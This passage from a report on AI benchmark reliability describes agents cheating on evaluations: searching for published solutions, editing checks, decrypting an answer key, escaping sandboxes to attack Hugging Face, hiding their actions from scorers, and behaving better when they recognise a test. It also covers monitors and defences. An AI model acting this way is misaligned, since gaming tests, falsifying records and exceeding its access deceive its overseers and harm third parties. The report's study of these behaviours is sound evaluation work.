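The supply of independent events is a harder limit. If one forecaster gives exactly the right probability of 50% to every event and another says 55%, the second's Brier score will be worse by only 0.0025 on average, and testers would need about 1,500 independent questions to detect that difference reliably. Forecasting tests can therefore stop separating the best systems as the systems' forecasts approach the true probabilities, even though the questions are always new. A hundred questions that depend on the same war or election may contain little more information than a few independent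 ones.

Databases can supply many more questions, but they make a test narrower. Paleka and colleagues reproduce an early breakdown of ForecastBench in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts. Those questions follow a few templates, so training a model on years of past conflict data could lead to task-type overfitting even though the answers to the test questions don't exist yet. As of July, the Institute planned to update these questions in autumn 2026.

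Forecasting tests also leave out much of what people want from forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Testers can't score such a forecast directly because they will see what happens after only one of the two election results.

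## Agents that tamper with the test

When a test asks an agent to predict an election, the agent can't look up the answer because it doesn't exist yet. In most other tests of agents, the answer is already on a web page, in a later version of the code or inside the scoring program, and an agent that can use a computer may be able to reach it. Taking the answer from there or interfering with the scoring is tampering.

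Test makers give agents this access on purpose. People want agents that can repair software, research a topic or find security flaws, and such work requires web access, programming tools and often shared computers. But an agent can find a published solution by searching the web, and one that can edit code may be able to edit the checks on its own work. A shared computer may hold files that the testers did not mean the agent to see. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the ability to run code gives an agent many new ways to find unintended solutions.

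New questions don't prevent most of these methods of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, placed problems from LiveCodeBench, the programming test with dated problems, in an environment where agents could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. Agents can do either as easily with a new problem as with an old one.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list eight design flaws that recur in agent benchmarks. On most of the ten benchmarks they audited, an attacker could get a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. That is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often ordinary agents exploit these flaws.

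### Cheating on security challenges

The security company Dreadnode measured this in July 2026 by giving 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). In each challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. The challenges come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so people have posted solutions online, and every agent had a web-search tool.

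Each model attempted each challenge under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second, a plain warning, told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The third, a stern warning, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

The researchers audited all 1,518 runs. A language model read each transcript, a program searched it for suspicious actions, and the language model reviewed the transcript again when their results differed. A person settled the remaining cases. The researchers excluded from the results 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without attempting the task.

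| Instructions | Runs with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Plain warning | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Stern warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

With no warning, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. They say GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold, because it earned only two of its ten passes without cheating.

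This probably overstates the inflation, because removing a flagged pass counts the challenge as a failure even though the agent might have solved it without the shortcut. With the plain warning, GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, one more than its total without the warning when passes that used cheating are included. Across the 21 models with results in both conditions, the pass rate without a warning was 42.4%, and the clean pass rate with the plain warning was 36.0%. By that comparison, cheating added about six points to the average score.

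Single results are noisy because each model tried each challenge only once per condition. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance. The changes for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 were larger than that. Contamination may also contribute to a clean pass, and an audit of the agent's actions would not reveal it.

Warnings are easy to add and worked well on average, but not on every model. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of challenges without a warning and on none with the stern warning. Qwen3 Coder Next tried to cheat on 17.4% in all three conditions. Eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating under the stern warning, and in seven runs the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

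The warnings also did little to stop agents from cheating by probing the test's own computers. The number of runs with such probing went from 15 to 20, a rise that could be chance, while the number with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25.

### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits had suggested that cheating on Cybench was rare. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's old transcripts in 2025 and found that agents solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another security test, where some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite the Meerkat study, a 2026 audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

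These percentages have different denominators. Hamin and Edelman counted successful cheats as a share of all runs. On that basis, Dreadnode's figure without a warning is 15% (78 of 506), still about 50 times as high as theirs. The Meerkat figure is a share of successful runs, so it should be compared with Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is still about 11 times as high.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the set-up and the definition of cheating. Dreadnode gave its agents search tools and, in the first condition, no rule against using them to find solutions. It also flagged any search that named the competition or the challenge, even if the agent found no answer. The 37.1% rate therefore applies to an old public test with open web access and no such rule, and other tests may have much lower rates.

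The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found rates in between. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it analysed tried to cheat on its security tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI's tasks have stated limits, so the closest comparison is Dreadnode's 18.6% rate with the plain warning. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

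Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found that more capable models cheat more, although NIST describes an earlier experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which they generally did. AISI suspects that training details matter more than ability, which would explain why the pattern varies between sets of models.

### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts online, so its testers can't cut off web access. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was taking a test, identified it as BrowseComp, and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

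Anthropic investigated and improved the software it uses to detect such cases. It corrected the scores in the system card for Opus 4.6, a report published with the model. The new software flagged 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test where several agents work together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The agents got eight right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also reran 11 flagged questions. The agents got five right, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

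So in 13 of 22 cases, the agents could find the answer without the leak. This supports the view that deleting every flagged pass, as Dreadnode does for its clean rate, makes models look weaker than they are. Anthropic did delete flagged passes when a single agent took the test. It marked three more of Opus 4.6's answers and nine more of Sonnet 4.6's as wrong without rerunning the questions, so those corrected scores may be slightly too low.

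The effect on the published scores was well under one point, but it could have been larger if more answers had leaked. Scale AI found a similar problem on other tests, where its search agents found the answers online for about 3% of questions, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. The 15% probably refers only to the affected questions, in which case the leaks added about half a point to the overall score.

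### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other computers. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a service they shared, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face.

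METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading and describe these agents as often unreliable, so the broad account is more certain than the exact counts.

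Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not submit them because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer or alter the records, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser concern.

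As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included a transcript check in the scoring, so the flags would have earned passing scores. Expecting an audit kept the agents from taking these easy points, but it also gave them a reason to falsify the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Audits depend on accurate records, so testers need to keep those records on a system that the agents can't change.

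An impossible task also led to an incident at AISI, where a model that could not solve a misconfigured challenge ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Researchers sometimes create impossible tasks on purpose, because any pass proves that the agent cheated. These two incidents suggest that such tasks should be run only in an environment with no connection to real systems.

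#### What happens when isolation fails

Isolating agents protects outsiders and also keeps the results of different runs independent. Suppose one agent in 100 would find a shortcut by itself. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the shortcut would produce about ten undeserved passes. If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery may produce hundreds. The usual margins of error would then be far too small, because their calculation assumes that the runs are independent.

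Shortcuts seem to spread easily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents cheated 33% of the time in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to see, and 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. These agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have encouraged them to cheat, so the increase is more informative than either rate.

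Most agents copied a cheat even when Vaid had labelled it as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70% of the time on a new problem, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Testers who let agents share work must therefore remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as from the scores. They must also treat any service that several sandboxes use, even one for installing software, as a possible connection between them.

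### Do the newest models cheat less?

A test published in December 2026 suggests that some AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety. It measures how often each of 20 models cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

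| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may not be real. The large differences are much harder to explain that way. Anthropic's and Google's newer models did better than their older ones, and OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

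Gray Swan measures more than test tampering. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Grok 4.7 has the second-highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test but was among the best models on Arena's Alignment Index, which measures unauthorised actions and false claims in real users' sessions. A low rate on either test is weak evidence about how an agent would behave on a different benchmark.

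Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. Telling the model in the first sentence of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment.

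If this holds more widely, low cheating rates in tests overstate how honest the models are in real work. Benchmark scores could still become more trustworthy, because an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test would inflate its scores less. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark, so recognising tests has not made it reliably honest on them.

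### Which defences keep the test realistic?

Auditing transcripts doesn't change the agent's environment, so it doesn't make the test less realistic. The simplest method, asking the agent whether it cheated, works badly. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not discuss it. Having a separate language model read the whole transcript works better. Gabor and colleagues found such judges highly effective in clear cases, while adding hidden test cases barely improved detection.

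People still have to check a monitor's flags, especially if cheating becomes rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If a third of 1,000 runs involve cheating, about 96% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, it flags about nine cheating runs and 20 honest ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no undetected cheating in them, but this can't rule out cheating that the reviewers missed.

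Testers can also move the scorer and its files to a computer that the agent can't reach. This prevents most interference with the scoring but doesn't stop an agent from finding a leaked answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Kouremetis and colleagues report that securing the environment cut the number of exploits in that benchmark by 87.7%. Such protections usually make a test only slightly less realistic, because testers can give the agent a copy of the tests to run and edit, as programmers do, and score its work with the originals.

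Cutting off web access reduces a test's realism the most. It would have prevented most of the cheating in Dreadnode's runs without a warning, since 161 of the 167 runs with attempted cheating involved web searches. But it would also have denied agents the documentation and research that a human expert would use. For a comparison of two simulated networks, AISI left internet access on because a real attacker would have it. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents then took unauthorised actions online. Blocking only the pages known to contain answers, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, keeps the test more realistic but misses leaks that nobody has found.

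*CTFusion* (2026), cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, argues that only live, unreleased challenges offer a lasting fix for security tests. With new challenges, testers can give agents web access without exposing them to published solutions, at least until a competitor posts one. However, new challenges don't protect the scorer or the computers around it from tampering.

Warnings also make a test somewhat less realistic, since few customers would give an agent a list of forbidden shortcuts. Adding a warning improves a test of what an agent can do honestly but weakens a test of what it does by default.

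Whatever the set-up, testers can publish scores with and without the flagged runs. Without a warning, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of Dreadnode's challenges, but 11 of Opus 4.8's passes and 4 of GPT-5.5's involved cheating. The clean scores, 8 and 15, understate what the models can do, because with the plain warning Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges cleanly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Rerunning the flagged tasks with the leak closed would give a third score that shows each model's ability much more directly.

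Developers rarely publish even two of these scores for security tests. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the reports of the seven developers in their study. Four evaluate their models' security skills, but none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating.
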